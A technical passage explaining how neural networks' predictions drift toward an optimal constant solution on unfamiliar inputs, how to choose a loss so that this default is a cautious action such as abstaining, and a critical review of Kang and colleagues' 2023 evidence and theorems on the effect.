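# Making neural networks fall back to a safe output on unfamiliar inputs

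## What the technique does and the terms it uses

A neural network produces an output for any input of the right format, even one quite unlike its training data. In many networks, predictions tend to move towards one fixed value as inputs grow less like the training data. A designer can choose the training objective so that this value is a cautious output, such as declining to answer, saying "I don't know" or predicting a low reward. The network then becomes cautious on unfamiliar inputs without a separate component to detect them.

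In a small image-recognition task, a system receives a photograph that belongs to one of ten classes, such as automobile, cat or truck. It earns 1 point for the right label, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 if it abstains (declines to give a label). Someone then adds increasing amounts of noise to photographs of automobiles until little but speckle is left. The designer wants the system to label the clean photographs, since most of those labels will be right, and to abstain on the speckle, because a guess among ten classes is usually wrong. The system should switch from labelling to abstaining somewhere in between, and the designer would prefer not to specify in advance how much noise, or what kind, is too much.

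An ordinary classifier never switches to abstaining. It outputs a probability for each class, and the system picks the most probable one. The probabilities may flatten as the noise grows, but one class still has the highest, and it won't be "abstain" because that was never the correct answer to a training picture. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) sets up this task with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and compares the ordinary classifier with a network that predicts the points each option will earn, including abstaining. The second network abstained more often as the noise rose, and the two did about equally well on clean pictures.

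### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the training data, to varying degrees. For example, an image of a car with light speckle is slightly OOD, and an image of pure speckle is very OOD.

The noisy automobiles are a case of *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, differs between training and use, but the probability of each label given the input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. A noisy image of an automobile should still be labelled "automobile". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Fog thicker than the designers allowed for has the same effect, as does a camera that starts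 to blur.

In *semantic shift*, the input belongs to a class that the training data did not contain. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a cat-or-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. Every label it can choose is wrong, so abstaining is the best it can do. Under covariate shift, a correct label exists, and a system that abstains may miss a correct answer it could have given. Kang and colleagues state their hypothesis for covariate shift.

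Much of the detection literature uses "OOD" more narrowly than this report does. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) treats a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution, because a classifier should still recognise the dog, and reserves "OOD" for new classes. Here the term covers both blurry images and new classes, because a detector that scores well for accepting blurry dogs does not help a system that mislabels them.

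### Abstaining and coverage

Classification in which the model may abstain goes by the name of *selective classification*. The idea is decades older than deep learning. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a selective classifier as a pair $(f, g)$: $f$ is an ordinary classifier, and $g(x)$ is 1 if the system gives out the label $f(x)$ and 0 if it returns "don't know". Two numbers then describe its performance. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that get an answer, the average of $g(x)$. *Selective risk* is the average loss on the answered inputs alone:

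$$R(f,g) = \frac{E[L(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

A system can usually lower its risk by answering less often. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 experiment, the plain classifier misclassified about 6.5% of pictures. When they let it abstain if its highest class probability fell below a threshold, its error on the held-out test pictures it answered fell to 0.9%, at a coverage of 79%, meaning it abstained on about a fifth of them. Their method also guarantees the chosen error rate with high probability, but only for inputs from the same distribution as the sample used to set the threshold, so the guarantee does not apply to the speckled automobiles.

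Someone has to choose how much coverage to give up. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two common formulations, which are to maximise coverage with a fixed upper limit on risk, or to minimise risk with a fixed lower limit on coverage. The ten-class task instead uses an *error cost* $c$, the penalty for a wrong answer when a right one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. In that task, $c = 4$. Geifman and El-Yaniv were wary of setting such penalties because in many applications nobody can say what a sensible value would be, and they ask the reader to imagine choosing the penalties for disengaging a car's autopilot. Their concern is fair, and it applies to the reward-predicting network above, which learned from those payoffs.

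### The optimal constant solution

A *loss function* $L(f, y)$ gives a number for how bad the prediction $f$ is when the true label is $y$. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the average loss down. Suppose, though, that the network had to ignore its input and produce the same output every time. The best such output is the *optimal constant solution* (OCS):

$$f^{*}_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

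The sum runs over the $N$ training labels $y_i$ and does not involve the inputs $x_i$, so a designer can compute the OCS from the labels and the loss before training. *Reversion* is the movement of a network's predictions towards the OCS as inputs become more OOD.

The OCS depends on the loss. With *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classifiers, the network outputs a probability $q_k$ for each class $k$, and the loss is $-\log q_y$, where $y$ is the true class. If a share $p_k$ of the training labels belongs to class $k$, a constant prediction has an average loss of $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, which is lowest when $q_k = p_k$. The OCS is therefore the list of class frequencies. With ten equally common classes, it is 10% for each, about as uncertain as a prediction can be. But if 95 of every 100 skin lesions in a training set are benign, the OCS is "95% benign", and a network that reverts on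 an unreadable picture moves towards a confident-looking prediction that the lesion is benign.

For *squared error*, $(f - y)^2$, the derivative of the average loss is zero when $f$ equals the mean of the labels, so the mean is the OCS. Kang and colleagues used this loss for the network that predicts points. Its OCS is the average points for each option over the training data, which is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a system that picks the option with the highest value abstains.

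The remaining loss, *Gaussian negative log-likelihood*, suits networks that predict a quantity together with a margin of uncertainty. The network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and up to constants the loss is

$$L = \log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The best constant $\mu$ is again the mean of the labels. With $\mu$ fixed there, let $s$ be the average squared distance of the labels from their mean; the average loss is $\log \sigma^2 + s/\sigma^2$, and setting its derivative to zero gives $\sigma^2 = s$. The OCS is the mean and variance of the training labels. (The appendix of Kang and colleagues prints this last quantity as $\sigma$, but the formula is that of the variance.)

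To illustrate the difference between the last two, suppose a network estimates people's ages from photographs and its training labels are 20, 40 and 60. Under squared error, the OCS is 40. Under Gaussian negative log-likelihood, it is 40 with a standard deviation of about 16. Given a face blurred beyond recognition, networks trained with either loss would drift towards 40, but only the second would also report a large standard deviation. An output of 40 from the first would look the same as its output for a clear photograph of a 40-year-old.

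So reversion alone does not make a model cautious. The *safe default* is the output or action the designer wants when an input is unfamiliar, and the technique is to choose the task and the loss so that the OCS leads to it.

### A detector with a fallback, or a default inside the model

The more familiar way to handle strange inputs is to build an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) gives the standard form. A function assigns each input a score $s(x)$, and the detector labels the input "in-distribution" if the score is at least a threshold $\tau$ and "out-of-distribution" otherwise. The score may be the classifier's highest class probability, or it may measure how close the network's internal features for the input are to those it produced on training data. Hodge and colleagues call a detector that uses the model's own features a filter, and one that runs as a second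 algorithm around the model a wrapper.

A detector needs a score that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, a threshold for raising an alarm, and a response to the alarm. Hodge and colleagues point out that an alarm may have to bring in a human or start a safe fallback, and that the system needs an architecture that can route decisions in real time. An alarm alone does not make the system safe. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a missed alarm lets a hazardous operation continue, while a false one shuts the system down unnecessarily or teaches operators to ignore alarms.

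A built-in default works without a tuned threshold, a second model, or training examples of unfamiliar inputs. However, the network must be able to express the safe default, and the default's payoff must be known when training starts, so that the designer can arrange for the OCS to favour it. The network must also revert to the OCS on the inputs it will meet in use. This has to be tested, because not every network does so on every input.

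Li and colleagues criticize detectors on the grounds that training a classifier rewards only the features that tell its training classes apart. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and a detector based on feature distance scored an AUROC of 0.54. (AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.) A built-in default would presumably do no better on those dogs, because the later layers can't detect that they should revert to it if the features they receive match a cat's.

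Li and colleagues' other main objection is less damaging to the built-in design. They argue that scores based on the classifier's uncertainty measure doubt about which familiar label applies, so an ambiguous but ordinary picture also raises them. This is a false alarm for a detector, but not an error for a system that loses 4 points per mistake, because that system should abstain on a picture that could equally be a cat or a dog, wherever the picture came from. Such a system has to decide whether an answer is worth giving, and novelty is only one reason it might not be.

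### How the expectation changed

For some years the common view was that networks are confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Some of the evidence came from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which presented images that no human could recognise but that image classifiers assigned to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence. A search procedure had evolved these images over many generations to maximise the network's confidence. Even so, when it worked pixel by pixel against a classifier of 1,000 kinds of object, the median confidence was only about 22% after 20,000 generations. The result is much better evidence of what an adversary can find than of how networks respond to noise or fog.

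Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that networks built from ReLUs, a common piecewise-linear unit, reach arbitrarily high confidence far enough from the training data. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that "far" in that proof means multiplying the input by a large enough number. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a photograph of an unfamiliar object is not far from the data in this sense.

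Evidence in the other direction had been available since 2016, when *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, examined the highest probability in a classifier's softmax output. Softmax is the final step that turns raw scores into probabilities. As the common view would suggest, this confidence could be high on unfamiliar inputs, and a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But real digits got even higher values, so confidence separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC was 0.95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against photographs of scenes, but only 0.61 for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested against weblogs, which resemble newspapers more closely than tweets do. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution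 Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their simple score as still not trivial to beat.

Published AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar inputs from softmax confidence ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, although this method should do no better than chance if networks cannot be uncertain about such inputs. Pearce and colleagues explained this partly by showing that OOD inputs tend to produce weaker activations in the last hidden layer, which make the softmax probabilities flatter.

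All of that concerned classifiers and their confidence. In 2023 Kang, Setlur and colleagues made a more general claim, first in a workshop poster, *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*, and then in the full paper, which replaced "cautiously" in the title with "predictably". The later word fits better, because the OCS need not be cautious. They treat the lower confidence of classifiers as one instance of reversion, since class frequencies are usually a much flatter prediction than the one a network makes for a clear picture. Their hypothesis also covers losses that don't involve confidence. It predicts that a network trained with Gaussian negative log-likelihood should output a *larger* variance on stranger inputs, as theirs did, which the claim that "OOD inputs give smaller outputs" does not predict. Kang and colleagues limit their claim to high-dimensional inputs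 such as images and text, and they write that they cannot yet fully characterise when, or how far, a designer may rely on it.

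## Why predictions drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs

Kang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, without any rotated or noisy images. They then rotated images of the digit 6 by increasing angles and added increasing amounts of noise to photographs of automobiles. With both cross-entropy and Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the average prediction started out specific to the 6 or the automobile and moved towards the OCS as the rotation or noise increased.

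### Eight datasets and three losses

To see whether this was a general pattern, they repeated the test on eight datasets, mostly with shifts that nobody had manufactured.

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes with synthetic corruptions of varying strength | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Sketches, and renditions in other styles | ResNet50 |
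| OfficeHome, product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
| BREEDS living-17 | The same classes, other subclasses | ResNet18 |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | The same classes, other subclasses | ResNet18 |
| SkinLesionPixels, medical images | Patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
| UTKFace, faces labelled with ages | Blurred faces | VGG-style network |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | DistilBERT |

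ResNet and VGG are families of convolutional image networks, and the number after "ResNet" is the number of layers. DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, a transformer language model from 2018. For the six datasets with class labels, Kang and colleagues trained one set of networks with cross-entropy and another with squared error. The second set predicted the points for each option in the task where the possible scores are 1, −4 and 0. For the skin lesion and face datasets, which have numerical labels, they used Gaussian negative log-likelihood. They trained each model five times.

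They then measured how unfamiliar each test set is with an *OOD score*, which comes from a separate, simple classifier trained to distinguish the test set from the training data. For images, they passed both sets through a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting features, using equal numbers of inputs from each set. The score is the average probability that this classifier gives to "test set" for inputs that come from it. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. For the reviews, they used a DistilBERT classifier in the same way.

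The other quantity is the distance between the network's predictions and the OCS. For the points models it is the average squared difference. For the models that output a probability distribution it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a classifier with predicted probabilities $q_k$ and class frequencies $p_k$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

With ten equally common classes, a prediction of 10% for each class is at distance 0 from the OCS, and a prediction that puts all its probability on one class is at distance $\log 10 \approx 2.3$.

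Kang and colleagues found that test sets with higher OOD scores had predictions closer to the OCS. This trend was fairly consistent across the losses, networks, and types of shift they tested. Exceptions included adversarial images and faces with one kind of noise, for which predictions moved away from the OCS.

The Gaussian models predicted larger variance on stranger inputs, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that such inputs just shrink every output towards 0. The standard deviation is one of the outputs, so it would have shrunk too. (This assumes that the network outputs the standard deviation directly, as Kang and colleagues write it. If it output the logarithm, a value that shrank from −2 to 0 would also mean a larger standard deviation.) The points models provide similar evidence. If their outputs had shrunk to 0, they would have predicted 0 points for every option,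 but the predicted points for the classes moved towards −3.5 as noise obscured the automobiles.

The Amazon result deserves the least weight of the eight. To enlarge the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the new users' reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, which Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline relies on, so this selection alone would probably bring the average prediction closer to the class frequencies, even if the reviews were not by new users. Amazon is also the only text dataset in the study and the only one tested with a transformer, so the study's evidence for both is weak.

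Both measures have problems, some of which Kang and colleagues point out. The OOD score measures how easily a classifier can tell the test set from the training data, which can be easy even when the test set is familiar. Suppose a network is trained on cars of all colours and tested only on red ones. The score would be high because colour distinguishes the test set, even though the training data included plenty of red cars. The score also has a maximum of 1, so it can't rank two test sets by unfamiliarity if a linear classifier separates both perfectly from the training data.

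The distance to the OCS is only comparable between datasets with similar label frequencies. In the example of the skin lesions that are 95% benign, a fully confident "benign" is $\log(1/0.95) \approx 0.05$ from the OCS, and a fully confident "malignant" is $\log(1/0.05) \approx 3$ away. On a test set with fewer malignant lesions, the predictions would be closer to the OCS on average even if the network labelled every picture correctly and confidently. Each point in the plots is also an average over a whole dataset, which falls whether every prediction moves part of the way to the OCS or half of them move all the way and the others stay where they were. The difference matters to a designer who relies on the fallback, because the predictions that don't move may be confident mistakes.

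### How the signal from the input fades

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by following an input through the layers. A layer takes a vector of features $\phi(x)$ from the layer before, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, adds a bias vector $b$, and applies a nonlinear function $a$. If $g$ stands for all the later layers, the whole network is

$$f(x) = g\big(a(W\phi(x) + b)\big)$$

In a network with this form, the input can affect the output only through $W\phi(x)$, because the biases are the same for every input. If $W\phi(x)$ shrinks to zero, the output is the constant $g(a(b))$. This explains the drift towards the OCS only if $W\phi(x)$ does shrink on unfamiliar inputs and the constant is close to the OCS.

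A matrix multiplies vectors by different factors depending on their direction. The singular value decomposition finds these directions and their factors, which are called singular values. When a few singular values are large and the rest are close to zero, the matrix is nearly *low-rank*, and it shrinks any vector perpendicular to the few directions with large singular values almost to zero. Kang and colleagues observe that trained weight matrices are often nearly low-rank, and that the features of training inputs lie largely along the directions with large singular values. The features of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions.

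For example, a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.1 turns familiar features of (1, 0) into (3, 0), which has length 3. Unfamiliar features of (0.3, 0.95) start with almost the same length but become (0.9, 0.095), which has length of about 0.9. If three more layers each weaken the unfamiliar signal by a further 30% relative to the familiar one, it ends up about a tenth as strong as the familiar one.

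For reversion, an unfamiliar input's features have to get weaker along the strong directions. Having something extra in the weak direction isn't enough. The same matrix turns features of (1, 0.95) into (3, 0.095), which is practically the same as its output for familiar inputs, so the later layers would treat the input as familiar. The directions that a matrix erases completely form its *null space*. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) treats the null space of the last layer as a weakness of detectors that compute their score from the logits, the raw scores before softmax. Two inputs whose features differ only within the null space have identical logits, however different the inputs are. The paper's remedy is an extra linear layer with fewer outputs, which leaves a smaller null space.

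Kang and colleagues therefore needed more than one measurement. In a four-layer MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 ResNet20, they divided the average squared length of $W\phi(x)$ on disturbed inputs by its average on training inputs. In the later layers, this ratio fell consistently as rotation or noise increased, and it fell further as the features passed through more layers. The share of the squared length of $\phi(x)$ that lies along the top singular directions of $W$ also fell. That share could have fallen only because $\phi(x)$ gained length along the weak directions, but together with the shrinking of $W\phi(x)$, its fall supports the explanation.

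To calculate the leftover constant, the researchers set the features at one of the last layers to zero, so that only the biases in the rest of the network determined the output. The result closely matched the OCS for both the cross-entropy models and the points models.

Nothing in the algebra makes this match automatic. Consider a last layer $W\phi(x) + b$ trained to convergence with squared error and no penalty on the bias. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

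$$b = \bar{y} - W\bar{\phi}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean label and $\bar{\phi}$ the mean feature vector over the training data. The bias equals the mean label, which is the OCS, only if the average features contribute nothing through $W$. A network could fit its training data perfectly well with a different split, in which part of the average comes from the features, and it would then fall back on some other constant when the features faded. The measurements suggest that these networks did not end up with such a split.

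Suppose a classifier has three classes, its last layer's biases reproduce the class frequencies, and a clear picture adds a signal of 5 to the logit of its own class. If the classes are equally common, the biases cancel, and when the signal fades to a fraction $s$ of its full strength, the class gets a probability of $e^{5s}/(e^{5s}+2)$. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for frequencies of 80%, 10% and 10%, with the signal on one of the rare classes.

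| Fraction of the signal left | Probability of the class, equal frequencies | Probability of the class, if rare (10%) | Probability of the common class (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

When the classes are equally frequent, the network predicts the same class until the signal is gone, and only its confidence changes. When one class is more common, the network has already switched to that class by the time 40% of the signal is left, and it then becomes more confident as the picture gets worse.

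Kang and colleagues repeated the three measurements on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and renditions, and found the same trends. They also compared MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with no normalisation, with batch normalisation and with layer normalisation. The trends were similar in all three, even though layer normalisation rescales each input's features to a standard size and so might be expected to undo the shrinkage. This may be because rescaling restores the length of a feature vector but not its direction, and the next weight matrix can shrink it again.

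### What the theorems establish

Kang and colleagues also tried to derive the shrinkage mathematically, in a setting simple enough for proofs. The network has $L$ layers of ReLUs and no biases:

$$f(x) = W_L\, a(W_{L-1} \cdots a(W_2\, a(W_1 x)))$$

Such a network is *homogeneous*, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number. It separates two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and is trained on the exponential loss $e^{-y f(x)}$ by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The inputs have length at most 1.

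Their Proposition 4.1 concerns familiar inputs. The *margin* of a training example is $y f(x)$, which is large when the network puts the example firmly in the right class. If every training example has a margin of at least $\gamma$, then with high probability the average length of the features at any layer $j$, over the training distribution, is at least

$$\frac{1}{C_0}\,(\gamma - \text{sampling error})$$

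The sampling error shrinks as the training set grows. The constant $C_0$ limits how much all the layers together can stretch a vector, and each layer can stretch it by a factor of at most $C_0^{1/L}$. The proof uses the fact that the final output has to be large. The later layers can amplify the features only by a limited factor, so the features must already be fairly large when they reach those layers.

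Theorem 4.1 is supposed to supply the other half, that outputs on unfamiliar inputs are small. It assumes that a shallower and narrower network can already fit the training data. In the deeper network that training then produces, each layer has one special direction. If the average length of the unfamiliar features along this direction is at most $\epsilon$ at any layer, then, up to constant factors,

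$$E_{\text{OOD}}\,|f(x)| \lesssim C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right)$$

Kang and colleagues interpret this to mean that features have to stay within a narrow space for the output to remain large. The second term in the brackets is a problem for this interpretation. In the proof, the term is an upper limit on the ratio of a weight matrix's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, and the spectral norm is the largest singular value. Their ratio is 1 for a matrix of rank one and greater than 1 for any other, so the second term can never be below 1.

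The right-hand side is therefore at least $C_0$, even when $\epsilon$ is zero. But the output can't exceed $C_0$ for any input, familiar or not, because the input has length at most 1 and the layers stretch it by at most $C_0$ in total. As printed, the theorem gives no better limit for unfamiliar inputs than this trivial one.

One step earlier, in equation 9 of the appendix, the proof contains a tighter bound. If $r$ is the ratio of the two norms, the part of the matrix outside its strongest direction has size at most $\sqrt{r^2 - 1}$ times the spectral norm. This bound vanishes as $r$ approaches 1. The proof then replaces $\sqrt{r^2-1}$ with the larger quantity $r$, so the resulting bound no longer vanishes.

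Keeping the tighter expression would repair the theorem if $r$ approached 1 in deep classifiers, but the proof's bound on $r$ approaches $\sqrt{2}$. The proof takes this bound from *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022). Kang and colleagues include the $\sqrt{2}$ in their equation 7, but then wrongly absorb it into a constant raised to the power $1/L$, which tends to 1 as depth increases. With the $\sqrt{2}$ restored, the bound on $\sqrt{r^2 - 1}$ tends to $\sqrt{2 - 1} = 1$, so as much of the matrix may lie outside the strongest direction as along it.

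The size of the problem is easy to compute for a particular case. Suppose a two-layer network can fit the data with weight matrices whose Frobenius norms are at most 3. The table gives the remainder for deeper networks as a multiple of the spectral norm.

| Depth $L$ | Remainder as printed in the theorem | Tighter expression in equation 9 | Tighter expression with $\sqrt{2}$ restored |
|---|---|---|---|
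| 10 | 1.26 | 0.77 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.22 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from Timor and colleagues' construction. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a deep network that has to carry a score of either sign needs one channel for positive values and another for negative ones. A deep classifier might then have two strong directions per layer instead of one. Two directions would still span a narrow space in a layer with hundreds of features, but the limit on $r$ doesn't establish that every layer is this narrow, because it applies to an average over layers. The limit also applies to the network with the smallest possible weights among those that fit the data with a margin of 1. Gradient flow is known to approach a stationary point of this minimization problem, which may not be its global optimum.

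Squared error looks more promising. For networks with a single non-negative output, Timor and colleagues prove a bound on the average ratio that does approach 1 as depth increases, so the tighter expression would vanish for a typical layer. The result again applies only to the solution with the smallest weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, encourages such solutions, but nobody has shown that gradient flow finds them without it.

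Depth also affects whether training produces low-rank weights. Timor and colleagues trained a two-layer network, two units wide, on just two data points, although a solution with a rank-one first layer existed. Of 288 runs, 79 reached negligible loss, and in all 79 the weight matrices had rank two, with neither direction close to negligible. They also prove that gradient flow does not reach the low-rank solution for a wide class of such two-point datasets.

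Even a repaired theorem would only describe what happens if unfamiliar features miss the strong directions. Kang and colleagues offer only a hypothesis for why this would happen, which is that training never adjusts the network to unfamiliar inputs. The case that features shrink therefore rests on the measurements.

Proposition 4.2 concerns the leftover constant, modeled as a single bias $b$ added to the output. According to the proposition, after long training $b$ is proportional to the sum of the labels of the *margin points*, the training examples with the smallest margin. Under the exponential loss, examples with larger margins contribute almost nothing to the gradient late in training, so the margin points determine the direction in which the bias moves.

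The OCS for this loss depends on all the labels. If a share $p$ of them is +1, the average loss of a constant output $f$ is $p e^{-f} + (1-p) e^{f}$, which is lowest at

$$f = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For 70% positive labels this is about 0.42. If the margin points are also 70% positive, their labels sum to a positive number and the bias has the right sign. If the rarer class is harder to recognise and supplies most of the margin points, the sum is negative and the network would fall back on the rare class. The proposition determines only the sign of the bias, since its size keeps growing as training continues. The close match that Kang and colleagues measured in real networks is a stronger result, but it has not been proved.

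### Other evidence on weaker features

Several groups had noticed weak features on unfamiliar inputs before anyone connected them to the OCS. In *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes produced much smaller feature norms for pictures from the other four, and the norm alone worked well as a score for spotting them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) found in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the features of OOD inputs concentrate around a single point. This fits with shrinkage and would explain why the predictions resemble one another, since inputs with nearly the same features get nearly the same output, but it doesn't explain why that output should be the OCS.

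*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes a reason for the weakness. A network learns to detect patterns that help it recognise its training classes. A new kind of object contains fewer of these patterns, so fewer features become active and the logits drop. On this view, a detector that flags low logits works because familiar features are missing, without having to detect anything new in the picture. In the paper's own CIFAR-10 test, again with six known classes and four new ones, pictures of known classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1, and pictures of new classes had about 6.

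They also checked whether the missing features belonged to the object or to its background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and held back seven others. To find the features that depended on the object, they blurred only the object in each picture and recorded which activations changed. They then compared the top logit for each new object with its usual value for the predicted class. For the picture scored as most novel, features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class accounted for a drop of 6.2. Features that become more active when the object is missing, and count against the class, accounted for another 1.1, and everything else for less than 0.2. Across 857 pictures of new objects, the features in favour of the class accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

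Among those 857 pictures, however, the new objects that were hardest to recognise as new activated the familiar features *more* than usual. Li and colleagues' experiment showed the same problem with dogs whose features overlapped with a cat's. Shrinkage is weakest where a new object resembles a known one. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports a similar pattern in detection. A digit classifier's detector had more trouble with Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, than with noise. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, unfamiliar pictures were harder to detect after resizing than after cropping, which breaks up the overall shape of an object.

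Dietterich and Guyer tested new classes, while Kang and colleagues mostly tested familiar classes in an unfamiliar form. Both found weaker features, so the effect is less likely to be specific to one type of shift. However, it is clearest in different layers of different networks. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) chooses a block of layers for each network by comparing the feature norms of training images with those of artificial OOD images made from them, rather than assuming that the last block is best.

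The claim that unfamiliar features miss the strong directions also has independent support. In *Don't forget the nullspace!*, Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023) showed on five datasets, including rotated digits and renditions of ImageNet classes, that test data from a new domain can lie in the null space of the features a network learned from its training domain. They treated this as a failure to fix, since a classifier that loses the signal also loses accuracy, and consistently improved OOD accuracy by projecting the features onto the directions that mattered most for training accuracy. Their remedy may work against a built-in default. If it restores a usable signal, the network has less need to fall back, but if it strengthens a misleading one, the network would be more confident in a wrong answer.

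More recent detection research uses the weak directions. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* splits a network's activations into a part that strongly affects the classifier's output and a part that hardly affects it. Under large shifts, the second part separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the raw activations did. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) similarly argues that the high variance of the main directions masks signs of a shift, such as sensor noise, in the remaining ones, and proposes a detector that examines the two separately. Both results fit the idea that training leaves a network with a few dominant directions. They also point to a limit of the built-in default, because the output layer can't use information that barely reaches it, while a separate detector can.

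The largest network in which Kang and colleagues traced the mechanism was a ResNet50. The closest check on newer image models is *Mahalanobis++* (2025), which examines two kinds of vision transformer, SwinV2 and ViT-B16. It studies the Mahalanobis score, which detects unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features usually vary. In a SwinV2 model, this score depended strongly on the feature norm. Unfamiliar inputs with small norms scored as familiar, and when the experimenters halved the norms of the unfamiliar features, the detector accepted every unfamiliar input.

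The paper says this violates the basic assumption behind norm-based detectors, which treat a small norm as a sign of unfamiliarity, and suggests that such detectors may need special training schemes. This is a reason not to assume that the norm result holds for every modern network, but it doesn't refute reversion. The halving was artificial, and the experiment measured how one detector responded to the norms without comparing the network's predictions with the OCS. Rescaling the features to a common length largely removed the problem. Some models performed well without the correction, and the paper compares the norms of four ViT-B16 networks with the same architecture, so training may matter as much as design.

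## Choosing the safe output and a loss that leads to it

A designer has little control over how fast the signal from an unfamiliar input fades inside a network, but can choose a loss whose OCS leads to the cautious action, as Kang and colleagues propose. In practice this takes five steps:

1. List the actions the system can take and what each one earns or loses, depending on the true answer.
2. Name the safe default, the action the system should take when an input is unreadable.
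3. Compute the OCS of the loss under consideration.
4. Work out which action the system would choose if the network's output were exactly the OCS, and check that it is the safe default.
5. If it isn't, change the loss, the training data or the rule that turns predictions into actions, and go back to step 3.

### The ten-class task worked through

The CIFAR-10 task has eleven actions, one for each class plus abstaining. The reward is 1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The safe default is to abstain.

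Suppose the designer starts with cross-entropy. Its OCS is 10% for each class and 0% for abstaining, so a system that picks the most probable action fails the check in step 4.

Now suppose the network predicts the payoff of each action and trains on squared error. Every training picture comes with eleven target values, which are 1 for its true class, −4 for each of the other nine and 0 for abstaining. The OCS is the average target for each action. "Cat" is right for a tenth of the pictures, so its average is

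$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

The other nine classes have the same average. Abstaining has an average of 0, the highest of the eleven, so this design passes.

Squared error suits the task because its OCS is a mean, and the mean payoff is the right quantity for comparing actions. A loss such as absolute error, $|f - y|$, can pass the check on the OCS and still be a bad choice for familiar inputs. The constant that minimises absolute error is the median target, which is −4 for every class, so the system would still abstain by default. But if a picture shows a cat with probability 0.6, the median payoff of "cat" is 1 and the system answers, although the mean payoff is $0.6 - 4 \times 0.4 = -1$. With absolute error, the system would answer whenever one class is more likely than not, however large the penalty.

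The check has to include every action, even ones that look cautious. Suppose the designer adds two vaguer labels, "some animal" and "some vehicle", with a reward of 0.5 when right and −0.5 when wrong. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, so the average reward for "some animal" is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. This is higher than the 0 for abstaining, so the system would call a heavily speckled automobile an animal. If the reward for a wrong vague label is −1 instead, the average drops to −0.1 and abstaining is the default again.

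### When a common class becomes the default

For a class that makes up a share $p$ of the training data, with an error cost of $c$, the OCS is

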